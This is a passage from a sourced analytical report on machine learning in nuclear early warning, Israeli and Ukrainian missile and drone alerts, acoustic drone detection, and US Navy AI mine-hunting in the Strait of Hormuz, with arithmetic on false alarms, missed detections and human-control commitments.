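Supporters of AI in warning systems argue that leaving it out has risks too. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from faults that people noticed too late. Mishra and Reiner describe software that learns from past data to predict when equipment will fail, monitors it continuously, and alerts operators to anything unusual. Such software might have detected the small error of 28 May 1980 that preceded the June alarms.

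NORAD solved that problem with simpler checks. Machine learning would probably help more with gradual faults that nobody has written a rule for, such as a sensor becoming slightly less reliable over several months. It would also create a new risk, because operators might ignore a correct warning if the software wrongly flagged a working sensor as faulty during an attack.

Supporters also hope AI will give leaders more time. Higgins estimates that an American president might have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and argues that AI could provide accurate information sooner. AI could plausibly process data faster, but in Blair's timetable the radars do not detect Russian missiles until at least ten minutes after launch. Saving a minute on the satellite data would give leaders another minute to think, but would not make the radar evidence arrive earlier.

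Leaders might also lose the extra minute if governments or commanders respond to faster warning by expecting faster decisions. Higgins warns of this and wants states to use AI to create time for decisions, not to rush them. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) reports that Strategic Command's stated aim in 2025 was to use AI to "enable and accelerate" human decision-making. The command could mean faster analysis followed by a longer discussion, but its wording doesn't make this clear.

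Critics worry that leaders will trust information without knowing how a machine shaped it. Shanahan fears that AI will create false confidence, especially when several systems influence one another. A mistake by AI used in intelligence analysis could change how officers interpret a warning, even if the warning system itself contained no AI. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, so a safety case for one filter would cover only a small part of the path information takes to the president.

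Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into these systems. The Federation of American Scientists says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and Mishra and Reiner count the rules that identify missile launches as AI. They disagree partly because they define AI differently. But the Space Force has also accepted missile-warning software that its developer says uses machine learning throughout, so Shanahan's statement now looks too strong under any common definition of AI.

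Engineers can learn to trust a machine they do not understand if they can test it often enough, as people do with many everyday products. They cannot test a nuclear warning system often enough to rely on its record, so they also need to understand how it works and why it should not fail. Neural networks are opaque, which makes that part of the safety case difficult.

Supporters can fairly reply that nobody can fully inspect an officer's reasoning either, and that officers have no better record of handling real attacks. But officers in June 1980 could give reasons that others could check, such as the lack of any sensor detection. Software could allow the same kind of check by showing the original sensor data and the detections it rejected, even if it could not explain its score.

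Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, so that one set of bad data would not affect them all. This would help only against errors the algorithms did not share. Higgins also recommends that decision-makers always have a source of information that does not depend on AI. For missile warning, this would mean keeping at least one way to examine satellite and radar data with simpler software.

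### Rules that change in a crisis

The sample safety case covers only peacetime. That limit matters, for example, because a site commander may relax the two-action rule for theatre warning messages in SI 534-16 during a crisis or war. The rule also does not provide a second opinion. Hayes stresses that it differs from the two-person rule because the same operator performs both actions, for example by pressing the release button twice.

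An invented example shows how much the change could affect a safety case. Suppose an operator accidentally sends one in every 10,000 messages with the two-action rule, and one in every 1,000 without it. At 20 messages on a quiet day, the station would send an accidental message about every 500 days with the rule. At 300 messages a day during a war, without the rule, it would send one about every three days. An accurate peacetime estimate would therefore understate the wartime rate by a factor of 150.

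SI 534-16 tells crews to cancel a false report immediately, by data message and by voice. It also warns that cancellation is harder in war because, during a real event, some commands may not answer and may leave the conference call to do more urgent work. Operators could still reach them in other ways, but a safety case could not assume that every correction would arrive as quickly as in peacetime.

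Dropping the second action may still be the right choice, since theatre warning already puts speed ahead of certainty. But the engineers would need a separate safety case for wartime use, with different error rates and perhaps a different limit on false alarms.

The two-action rule applies to theatre warning, and the public parts of the instruction show no equivalent relaxation for strategic warning, but AI could bring similar changes to either system. For example, the software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026 must work with and without human approval of each step. If commanders can switch between these modes, evidence from one mode does not show that another is safe. The safety case should state who may change the mode, under what conditions, and what evidence supports the use of each mode.

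### Promises about the launch decision

Governments have so far made promises mainly about the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The paper did not mention AI, according to Shanahan. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed, with military AI in mind, that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Higgins lists these four countries as having made such promises, but not Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

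The 2022 wording could cover warning, because warning helps to inform a president's decision. The agreement between China and the United States covers only the decision itself, so a president could receive a false warning from an AI system, freely decide to launch and still comply with the agreement.

Even the broader promise does not specify how much human involvement is enough. If software discards thousands of tracks and an officer approves the one that remains, a person has taken part in the warning but has not checked most of the software's decisions. A law Congress passed for the 2025 fiscal year has a similar gap. As Hays explains, its stated policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, which comes after the warning.

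In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they would ensure this. The Assembly cannot make these demands legally binding.

The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. Four of them had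 already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. These four may have objected to outside scrutiny or to the resolution's wording more than to its basic principle, but their votes make it harder to turn their promises into shared rules.

The same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The resolution provided for further discussions in Geneva but did not set a standard for nuclear warning.

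The resolution on nuclear weapons does not mention early warning by name. The term "command, control and communications" often includes it, but a state could read the term more narrowly and argue that human control of launch orders was enough. The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its next session, which began in September 2026.

In early December 2026, a smaller group of states, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, was more explicit. At their conference, they warned about AI in "early warning systems" and in command and control, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. According to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

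## Civilian missile and drone alerts in Israel and Ukraine

The theatre warning systems of Israel and Ukraine have a long record of use during real attacks, unlike nuclear warning systems. The two countries have had tens of thousands of missiles and drones fired at them, and their civilians usually find out within minutes whether a warning was right.

### From a tracked missile to a siren

The Israeli Air Force detects a launch, tracks the missile and predicts where it will land. It passes this information to the Home Front Command, the part of the military that protects civilians. An Israeli military official described the Command's system in The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*. The system divides the country into about 1,700 districts, each with a set warning time of 15 to 90 seconds. It matches the threatened area to these districts, adds places where debris from an interception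 may fall, and sends the warning.

If a missile comes from as far away as Iran, people in Israel first get an advance alert on their phones telling them to move closer to a shelter. The siren follows, and then an all-clear. Rockets fired from just across the border may leave time only for the siren.

The districts were much larger during Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, when the country had 25 of them, according to Ifrah's AFP report *Israel using AI to fine-tune air raid alert system* (2026). Ynetnews' *IDF narrows missile warning zones to reduce false alerts* reports that advance alerts covered four broad regions until March 2026, when the Command replaced them with 21 zones. These alerts still reach some phones outside the intended zones because phone masts do not follow the zone boundaries.

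### What AI does in the Israeli system

Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn* (March 2026), the fullest account of AI's role, describes software that draws on about 60,000 recorded flight paths of missiles and drones launched at Israel since 7 October 2023. The records include launch points, speeds, weather and landing points. During an attack, the software recommends to the Home Front Command which alert to issue, to whom and when.

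The only named military source is Ran Kochav, a retired commander of Israel's air defences. Ifrah also takes the figure of 60,000 from Kochav, so the two reports are not independent. Israel's State Comptroller (2025), the government auditor, counted more than 26,000 aerial threats up to early October 2024. To reach 60,000 by March 2026, Israel would have had to face another 34,000 in 17 months. That is nearly the rate of the first year, although a ceasefire with Hezbollah began in November 2024. The two figures may count different things.

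The official who spoke to The Media Line contradicted the claim about AI, saying, "It's not something that we use right now". Ynetnews reports that a new military unit, Bina, is researching AI for public warnings and for predicting impact zones, so this work appears to be unfinished.

Both accounts could be true if the air force uses AI to predict impact points and the Command's own alert system does not. That would not explain the claim about recommending alerts, and no independent test of that claim appears to be public. Smaller alert areas do not prove that AI is responsible, because ordinary physics gives a good estimate of where a ballistic missile will land once its engine stops. Data from past flights would probably help most with what the physics leaves out, such as how a missile breaks up or where debris falls.

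### Warning ten districts when one will be hit

As an invented example, suppose a missile will hit one of ten districts, each with 10,000 people, and software ranks the districts by likelihood. The missile hits the top-ranked district in 60% of cases, one of the next two in 30%, one of the two after that in 8%, and one of the remaining five in 2%. The Command has to choose how many districts to warn, starting with the most likely.

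| Districts warned | Chance that the district hit gets no warning | People who shelter needlessly, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4,000 |
| 3 | 10% | 21,000 |
| 5 | 2% | 40,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 90,000 |

If the Command warns all ten districts, no error in the predicted impact point will cause a missed warning, but nine districts will get a false alarm. The number of needless trips for each missed warning prevented also rises, from about 57,000 when the Command expands the warning from one district to three, to about 2.5 million when it expands from five to ten.

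Better prediction eases the trade-off between missed strikes and needless warnings. If the three most likely districts included the one hit 98% of the time instead of 90%, the Command could warn three districts rather than five without missing more strikes, and needless trips to shelter would fall by half.

The missile in this example is real, so the military could reasonably count the alert as correct even though 90,000 people remember it as false. Anyone publishing a rate of false alerts would need to explain how they count such cases.

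Needless trips to shelters also injure people. Ynetnews' *Over 2,000 Israelis injured rushing to shelters* cites Health Ministry figures showing that 2,138 people went to hospital in the first month of the 2026 war after being hurt on the way to a shelter. Five, all aged 70 or older, were seriously injured. Some people were running from missiles that did land nearby, so over-warning caused only part of this harm. The official who spoke to The Media Line gave other reasons for keeping alert areas small, including lost schooling, damage to the economy and public trust.

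### Warning times, false alerts and missed alerts

On 1 March 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported the Home Front Command's claim that people received a general warning 10 to 20 minutes before a threat and a siren about 90 seconds before it. Later that month, Times of Israel journalists checked some alerts for *Home Front Command issues shorter alerts for Iranian missiles this evening*. They found gaps of one to three minutes between the advance alert and the siren one evening, compared with roughly four to eight minutes in earlier attacks. Even after adding the 90 seconds between siren and threat, all of these warnings were shorter than the claimed minimum of ten minutes. The sample is small, but it is the closest available to an independent measurement.

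The Times of Israel reported that the military attributed the short warnings to operational factors and said sirens might sometimes sound with no advance alert. This happened before one Iranian barrage, when a technical malfunction stopped the phone alert from going out, according to Ynetnews.

An alert can come earlier if it is based on weaker evidence. In June 2025 the Command tried warning people when it saw Iran preparing to fire. One such alert was meant to keep people near shelters for 30 minutes but kept them there for about four hours because Iran did not fire when expected, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Command soon abandoned these alerts and instead promised ten minutes' warning once a launch was confirmed, according to JNS's *IDF to abandon pre-launch warnings urging civilians to stay near bomb shelters*.

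No official rate of false or missed alerts appears to be public, but individual failures have been reported. On 12 July 2026 people in central Israel received an advance alert of missiles from Iran, but none came. Ben Kimon and Fox (2026) reported on the Hebrew news site Ynet that the military blamed a technical fault. Hertz (2026), on the Hebrew site Kikar HaShabbat, reported a suspicion that the system had mistaken launches from Iran towards Jordan for an attack on Israel. If so, the system detected the launches correctly but failed to discriminate between threats to Israel and other launches.

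The Israeli military also failed to identify two attack drones from Yemen as threats. In July 2024 a drone hit a building in Tel Aviv after an operator had classified it as harmless. An Israeli Air Force official told Janes that the force did not use automatic classification and relied on operators to interpret the radar data. In September 2025 another drone hit Ramon Airport in southern Israel, and no siren sounded. Izso, Ebrahim and colleagues reported for CNN that the military had detected the drone but had not classified it as hostile. An automatic classifier might have identified either drone as a threat, or it might have made the same mistake.

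A missile that hit Haifa in June 2025 is a clearer case of missed detection. Its warhead separated in flight, the defences tracked only the rear section, and no sirens sounded. But the Command had sent an advance alert to phones in Haifa. Most people were therefore already seeking shelter, according to an account of the military inquiry reproduced by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm.

### Whether people stop taking shelter

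The best evidence on repeated alerts comes from Ukraine. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly after an alert, but this response weakened substantially over the months.

The phones also recorded less downward movement in the later months, which suggests that people had not simply switched to sheltering in basements. The response weakened just as much among people who were away from home, so finding shelter closer to home or moving to an inner room seem unlikely to explain the change.

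People's response to alerts faded in much the same way in places with many recent false alarms as in places with few. It faded more where people had recently spent longer under alert, which suggests fatigue rather than distrust of inaccurate alerts. If the same is true in Israel, smaller alert areas could help mainly by reducing the number of alerts each person gets, even if people pay little attention to how accurate those alerts are.

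Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the response to alerts prevented casualties equal to 35 to 45% of those that occurred. This is a reduction of about 26 to 31% from the casualties that would otherwise have occurred. They also estimate that 8 to 15% of the observed casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Both estimates depend on the link the researchers found between movement and casualties early in the war.

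Israel has no equivalent study of the 2026 war, but Myers JDC Brookdale surveyed 1,000 people in late March. Its *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public during Operation "Roaring Lion"* (2026) found that 66% always went to a protected space when a siren sounded and another 16% usually did. Among those who did not always go, more than half gave reasons to do with motivation or risk, such as fatigue or a belief that a missile was unlikely to hit them. Having a shelter nearby also mattered, since 93% of people with a protected room in their flat or on their floor always or usually used it.

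These self-reports, made after a month of war, cannot show whether behaviour had changed. The military official told The Media Line that there was no clear sign of a significant decline. That may be right, but the decline in Ukraine became clear only over several months.

### How Ukraine locates a drone by its sound

Hills and the curve of the Earth can hide low-flying drones from radar, so Ukraine also detects them by sound. Its main acoustic network, Sky Fortress, began as a project to detect Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones with noisy piston engines. Warsight's *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026) describes the sensor as a microphone in a small curved dish that concentrates sound, connected to a processor and mounted on a radio tower or telephone pole.

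The software first has to classify the sound. Developers of Zvook, a related Ukrainian system, trained it on hundreds of thousands of recordings to distinguish the engine of a Shahed drone or cruise missile from traffic, wind, farm machinery and barking dogs, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz.

To locate the source, the system can compare when the sound reaches different microphones. The Ukrainian news site Focus explains the method used by FENEK, another Ukrainian sensor. For two microphones a distance *d* apart, the delay is

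delay = *d* × cos θ ÷ *c*,

where θ is the angle between the line through the microphones and the direction of the sound, and *c* is the speed of sound, about 340 metres a second. With microphones 20 centimetres apart, a delay of 0.29 milliseconds means an angle of about 60 degrees. One sensor gives only a direction, so the system needs bearings from at least two to find a position. FENEK's manufacturer claims accuracy to within two degrees, which is an error of about 100 metres at a distance of three kilometres.

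The time sound takes to travel shortens the warning an acoustic sensor can give. FENEK's stated range for a cruise missile is five kilometres, which the missile covers in 20 seconds. Its sound takes nearly 15 seconds to travel that distance, so a sensor directly in the missile's path would detect it only about five seconds before it passed overhead. A Shahed is much slower, and its sound from three kilometres away would arrive about 50 seconds before the drone. Placing sensors far from the target gives longer warnings, since a Shahed needs more than half an hour to fly 100 kilometres.

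### Size, cost and performance

In July 2024 Ukraine had almost 10,000 Sky Fortress sensors costing under $500 each, according to Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). By November 2026 Warsight put the number at 14,000 to 15,000, at less than $1,000 each. NATO official Tom Goffus said the network covered the whole country below 1,000 metres and cost less than €50 million, Euromaidan Press reported. Lithuania began deploying a pilot version in October 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026).

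The claim of complete coverage may be exaggerated. Ukraine controls roughly 485,000 square kilometres, so 14,000 evenly spread sensors would each have to cover about 35 square kilometres. A sensor with a range of three kilometres covers 28, and at least two sensors must detect the same drone to locate it. Either Sky Fortress sensors have a longer range than FENEK's, or they are concentrated along likely routes.

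The best-known performance figure for Ukraine's acoustic sensor network is that Ukraine stopped 80 of 84 drones in one attack. *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026) includes this figure. NSATU, the NATO command that coordinates aid to Ukraine, drew on press reports for the paper and used AI tools to help prepare it. The figure counts interceptions, not detections, so it also depends on the gunners and perhaps on radar. The network may have detected all 84 drones, or missed some that radar found.

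Other estimates conflict. Riki Ellison, who leads an American group that promotes missile defence, said in 2024 that Sky Fortress detected most of Russia's attack drones, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. Topwar, a Russian military website, reports a Ukrainian claim that acoustic sensors account for 20% of detections. Neither source gives a false-alarm rate. Sky Fortress also sends its data to gun crews, so its mistakes can waste ammunition or endanger friendly aircraft as well as disturb civilians.

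### Noise, new engines and lost connections

Wind, humidity and temperature change how far sound carries. Topwar gives FENEK's range as two to ten kilometres, depending largely on the weather. On a windy night, engineers could lower the alarm threshold to detect fainter engines, but the software would then mistake more tractors and motorcycles for drones.

The software has trouble recognizing new engines, much as infrared classifiers have trouble with new missiles. Developers can record a new engine's sound once it has appeared over Ukraine, but the first drones may get through. NSATU also warns about decoys. A cheap unarmed drone with a Shahed's engine would sound like a Shahed and could draw gunners away from the real attack. An engine's sound also cannot reveal who launched the drone. This matters in Lithuania, where, according to Warsight, Ukrainian drones have reportedly strayed after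 Russian jamming.

Losing one sensor leaves a small gap that its neighbours may partly cover. A power cut or a failed phone network could cut off every sensor in a region at once, and the map would look the same as on a night without attacks. Regular status messages from each sensor would let operators distinguish an outage from a lack of threats. NORAD used line checks for this purpose in 1980, and their format also shows how such messages can go wrong.

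### Why a good record here does not carry over to nuclear warning

Theatre warning systems are used constantly. Ynetnews' *Want to take a shower?* reports that the Home Front Command recorded more than 13,000 sirens on the first day of the 2026 war. Engineers can check a prediction program against thousands of real launches, which they cannot do for a nuclear attack on a homeland.

The two kinds of system also have different tasks. During a war, Israeli software mostly has to predict where a real missile will land. Strategic warning systems have to establish whether an attack is happening at all, usually in peacetime, when almost every alarm is false. A program could be excellent at the first task without ever having been tested on the second.

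False alerts in Israel disrupt sleep and work, and sometimes lead to injuries such as broken hips. The Command can send a correction and narrow its zones the following week, so it can risk warning too often. If it did mistake launches towards Jordan for an attack in July 2026, the mistake caused a needless phone alert on a Sunday morning. A similar mistake in strategic warning could contribute to a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

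## AI mine detection in the Strait of Hormuz

A sea mine can lie undetected for months, whereas people usually learn within minutes whether a missile warning was right. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the 2026 war, and Iran said after the war began that it had laid mines there. In June, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated that there were about 80 mines in key shipping lanes. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) takes that figure from the Financial Times, which also reported that small American teams had spent four months hunting for the mines, mostly at night.

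In mine detection, a crew loses some hours when a false alarm turns out to be a rock or a fish trap, but a missed mine can sink a ship whose captain thought the lane was clear.

### Project AMMO

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the US Navy's programme for finding underwater mines with machine learning. The Navy's Expeditionary Missions office, which equips underwater bomb-disposal teams, began it with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2022. The Navy's underwater drones already used software to recognise possible mines, but the Navy had no good way to monitor that software in service or update it, according to Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*.

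Domino, a San Francisco company, supplies the platform on which the Navy and its contractors train, store and release the recognition models. Four other companies provide tools that plug into it. Their first contracts had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million, Bloomberg reported in 2024. Domino then won $16.5 million in April 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A year later, it won a contract worth up to $99.7 million.

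The Reuters report *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) presents the last contract as part of the hunt for Iranian mines. But Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, mentioned Hormuz only in a hypothetical example, and there appears to be no public confirmation that AMMO's software found any mines there.

A DIU official told Bloomberg that the Navy was exploring how the technology could also identify enemy ships and aircraft. Unlike mine detection, which leads at most to the destruction of a mine, identifying a ship could lead to an attack on its crew.

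### From a sonar echo to an explosive charge

The Navy has several mine-hunting systems, and they differ in detail. A mine on the seabed would go through roughly these steps:

1. An underwater drone, or an unmanned boat towing a sonar, follows planned tracks. The sonar sends out sound and turns the echoes into an image, in which a mine may appear as a bright spot with a dark shadow behind it.
2. A classifier compares objects in the image with the examples it learned from and marks those that resemble mines. Some drones do this during the mission. With others, the crew recovers the drone and analyses its data afterwards.
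3. Sailors review the marked images and choose which objects need a second look. A vehicle returns to the recorded position, which may be several metres off, and has to find the object again.
4. The vehicle takes a close image with a camera or a more detailed sonar, and a person decides whether the object is a mine.
5. Divers attach an explosive charge and detonate it, or a robotic craft destroys the mine. The crew then checks that it is gone.

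AI mainly changes the second and third steps. DIU officials told Bloomberg that AI had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and took two days less. These figures measure savings in time and labour, so they don't show whether the software misses more mines than the sailors did.

In the third step, a sailor who reviews the marked images can reject a false alarm, such as a fish trap, but will not notice a mine that the software left unmarked. The missile-warning filter for false tracks has the same weakness if it hides the tracks it rejects.

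The Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* (2026), a contest for companies with mine-hunting vehicles, sets preferred minimum rates for seabed mines of 60% for classifying them, 60% for finding them again and 70% for destroying them. A system that only just met all three would take a mine from classification to destruction about 25% of the time on a single attempt (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7). Failures after classification are easier to notice, because a crew that cannot find an object again knows this and can go back, but has no reason to return to a mine that the classifier failed to recognise.

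The contest requires a person to authorise the destruction of each mine, although DIU also wants vehicles that need no more than three operator decisions per track. The contest's rates are targets and do not show how well the fleet performs.

### Why a new seabed calls for a new model

Nick Ksiazek, the Marine major who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that identifying objects on sand is different from identifying them on rock or among debris. On flat sand, a mine's echo and shadow stand out. Boulders cast similar shadows, and a mine in soft mud may sink until it casts almost no shadow. If every mine in the training images was a cylinder on sand, the classifier may have learned to associate neat, straight shadows with mines. It could then miss a rounded mine or mistake a straight-edged rock for a mine.

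A seabed with more clutter can produce more false alarms even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. DIU's contest requires vehicles that attack seabed mines to reject 95% of clutter. At that rate, a vehicle would wrongly mark one of 20 harmless mine-sized objects on a sandy stretch as a mine, and 50 of 1,000 on a rocky stretch.

In May 2019, US Navy sailors ran 12 missions near the entrance to Boston harbour to test Knifefish, an underwater drone whose data went through machine-learning software after each mission. *Knifefish UUV*, a report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), states that the test areas resembled those in which the developers had trained the software, and that the types of mine were the same. DOT&E therefore could not tell how Knifefish would perform on unfamiliar seabeds or against other mines. The tests also provided no data on how well it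 distinguished mines from harmless objects.

A more recent trial has a similar limit. The news site RBC-Ukraine reported in July 2026 that University of Miami researchers had placed dummy munitions and decoys in shallow water in the Florida Keys and scanned them from drones for several weeks as silt and weed built up. Their AI found every munition and raised few false alarms, but the researchers still need to test it on muddier and more overgrown seabeds and on other sizes of munition.

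Robinson gave the example of a drone trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that the Navy suddenly needs in Hormuz. With Domino's technology, he said, the Navy could be ready "in a week rather than a year". That assumes someone already has suitable images of Iranian mines. The Financial Times cited only one confirmed sighting of a mine in the strait, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. The Navy may initially have had to rely on replicas, simulations or mines captured earlier, and faster training would not have helped much without such examples.

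### Six days to update a model

The best-known claim about AMMO is that updates which used to take up to six months now take days. This claim comes mainly from Domino Data Lab, which has changed its figures. In June 2024, the company said that the time needed to retrain a model had fallen from 12 months to two weeks, and the time to install it on drones from six months to two weeks (Domino Data Lab, 2024). Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives six days for each. Ksiazek also told Bloomberg that installation time had fallen from six months to less than a week, but he was leading the project, so he was not an independent source.

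The Navy used to update the software only when a drone came in for hardware maintenance, which caused much of the delay and had little to do with AI. It can now send a new model to a drone that has surfaced. This change can shorten the delay without reducing testing.

The fall in retraining time is harder to judge, because there appears to be no public list of the tests that a new model must pass. Navy slides by Captain Cameron Chen include "performance validation" among AMMO's tools, so some testing presumably remains. In six days, engineers could easily run a model on thousands of stored sonar images. Those images should include older mines, because a model retrained on new types can get worse at recognising earlier ones.

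DIU's contest allowed nearly five weeks for tests on the water and another two for analysis, much longer than a six-day update cycle. Under the statistical rule that applies to missile warning, engineers would need about 300 independent encounters with mines, and no misses, to show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of them. They are unlikely to manage that at sea in six days, so most of the evidence for a fast update probably comes from stored or simulated images.

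Waiting is also risky, because a drone might fail for six months to recognise a mine that the Navy already knows about. As a compromise, the Navy could run the old and new models together until sea trials are complete, and investigate anything that either one marks. Crews would have more false contacts to check, but an update could not make them miss a mine that the old model would have found.

AMMO's tools keep records. Chen's slides list experiment tracking and "model lineage", which normally means a history of the data and earlier versions behind each model. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes software that compares incoming images with the training data, alerts developers when the two differ and helps explain misclassifications. Domino calls the resulting intelligence "audit-ready" but does not say what an auditor would receive.

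These tools can show that a drone has entered unfamiliar conditions, or that a marked object turned out to be a rock. They cannot directly record a missed mine, because the software has treated it as ordinary seabed. The Navy would learn of the error only from another search or an explosion. Reviewers investigating the error would need the original sonar images, including those in which the software marked nothing, and the version of the model the drone was using at the time.

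Mine-hunting sonar may also fail to record any images. In *Demining Hormuz*, Spendley and Johnston describe a leaked Navy briefing about a different system, the mine-hunting equipment on littoral combat ships. On several missions its sonar recorded no data, and the crews found out only when they analyzed the missions afterwards. Spendley and Johnston's outlet, Hunterbrook Media, has an affiliated investment fund that may trade on its reporting, though the outlet said the fund held no related positions when the article appeared.

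### No public detection rate

Neither the Navy nor the companies appear to have published what share of mines AMMO's models find or how many false alarms they raise. A Navy commander quoted by Domino said his force could update the models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance", but gave no figure.

Results for the Navy's other mine-hunting systems are scarce and mostly discouraging. Knifefish found six of eight mines in an early test, according to Defense One's *Navy Knifefish undersea drone finds mines in test* (2017). With so few mines, the true detection rate could have been from about 35% to 97%. The detailed results of the 2019 tests are classified, and the Navy dropped Knifefish from the littoral combat ships' mine-hunting equipment in the 2024 fiscal year, according to that year's edition of DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*. DOT&E also reported that a 2012 assessment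 found that another part of the equipment, a helicopter-borne laser detector, missed the Navy's target for detection and produced many false contacts.

In June 2025, the Secretary of the Navy certified these ships, together with other mine-clearing forces, to replace the old minesweepers in the Middle East. In March 2026, DOT&E reported that it still lacked the data to determine whether the ships' equipment was effective, and that the Navy had run no operational tests of it in fiscal year 2025. The analyst Ethan Connell told Military Times that in tests off California the equipment sometimes reported more mines than were there and sometimes fewer. The Navy's top officer nevertheless called the equipment "a very good package", according to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is ‘a very good package’*.

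None of this measures AMMO, whose main test case is a different family of drones, the MK 18. The public version of GAO's audit of the Navy's robotic systems, *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), covers leadership and organisation and gives no results for mine detection.

The detection rate for the Hormuz clearance cannot be calculated, because nobody outside Iran knows how many mines there were. Shipping executives told the Financial Times they were confident that the southern part, near Oman, was clear, but there was less certainty about the rest. Maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes by early September, but this is only weak evidence that the search succeeded, because ships were using the southern route and analysts doubted some of Iran's claims about where it had laid mines.

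### The arithmetic of a missed mine

If a lane contains 20 mines and a search finds each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of finding them all is *p*²⁰. When *p* is 0.9, that chance is 12%, and the search misses two mines on average. When *p* is 0.99, the chance is 82%. A 95% chance of finding all 20 requires a *p* of about 0.997. With 80 mines, the number reported in Hormuz, a *p* of 0.99 gives only a 45% chance of finding every one.

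Crews can search the same area again. If each pass has an independent 90% chance of finding a mine, two passes together have a 99% chance. But the passes are not independent if the classifier always misses a certain type of mine. The last column of this table assumes that each mine has a 1 in 20 chance of being that type. It also assumes that the software finds the others 94.7% of the time, which keeps its overall rate on the first pass at 90%.

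| Passes | Chance of finding all 20 mines if passes are independent | Chance if 1 mine in 20 defeats every pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 82% | 34% |
| 3 | 98% | 36% |

More passes cannot raise the last figure above 36%. A second or third pass that found nothing new would also mislead the crew, because it would seem to confirm that the lane was clear. The result would be the same if the remaining mines were of a type that the software could not recognise.

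Searching again with a different method would help more than repeating the same one, which is why missile warning uses both infrared and radar. A camera may recognise an object that sonar does not, but cameras usually examine only objects that the sonar has already marked. According to Spendley and Johnston, the Navy's cameras also struggled to identify mines in the fairly clear water off southern California, and the Gulf is murkier.

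Minesweeping clears mines without having to recognise them. A vehicle imitates a ship's noise and magnetic field so that mines detonate harmlessly, although this does not work on every type of mine. The Navy has an unmanned minesweeping system, but Military Times reports that testers in 2022 found it available for use only 29% of the time.

Even a perfect search is out of date once someone lays another mine. On 29 November 2026, American forces destroyed an unmanned boat that Iran was using to try to mine the strait, according to *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026).

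### Landmines in Ukraine

The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, is testing similar machine-learning software in Ukraine to locate minefields and other explosive remnants of war in footage from aerial drones. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, is investing $4 million to support the trials.

Locating a minefield is much easier than clearing one. If 20 mines are visible from the air and the software has a 30% chance of finding each one, it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one, which is enough to mark the field as dangerous. For clearance, the International Mine Action Standards require deminers to remove or destroy all explosive hazards in a specified area, down to a specified depth. In a field of 200 mines, a method with a 99% chance of finding each mine would have only a 13% chance of finding them all.

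An ordinary camera also cannot detect a mine that is buried or under thick vegetation, so deminers still have to search the ground before they can declare a field clear. If the software wrongly marks a safe field as mined, a farmer may be unable to use it until a team has checked it. A team may never check a field where all the mines are buried if people treat the software's failure to find any as proof of safety.

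## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over missile defence

Missile defence usually leaves a person much less time than mine clearance does to examine an object before ordering its destruction. It became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

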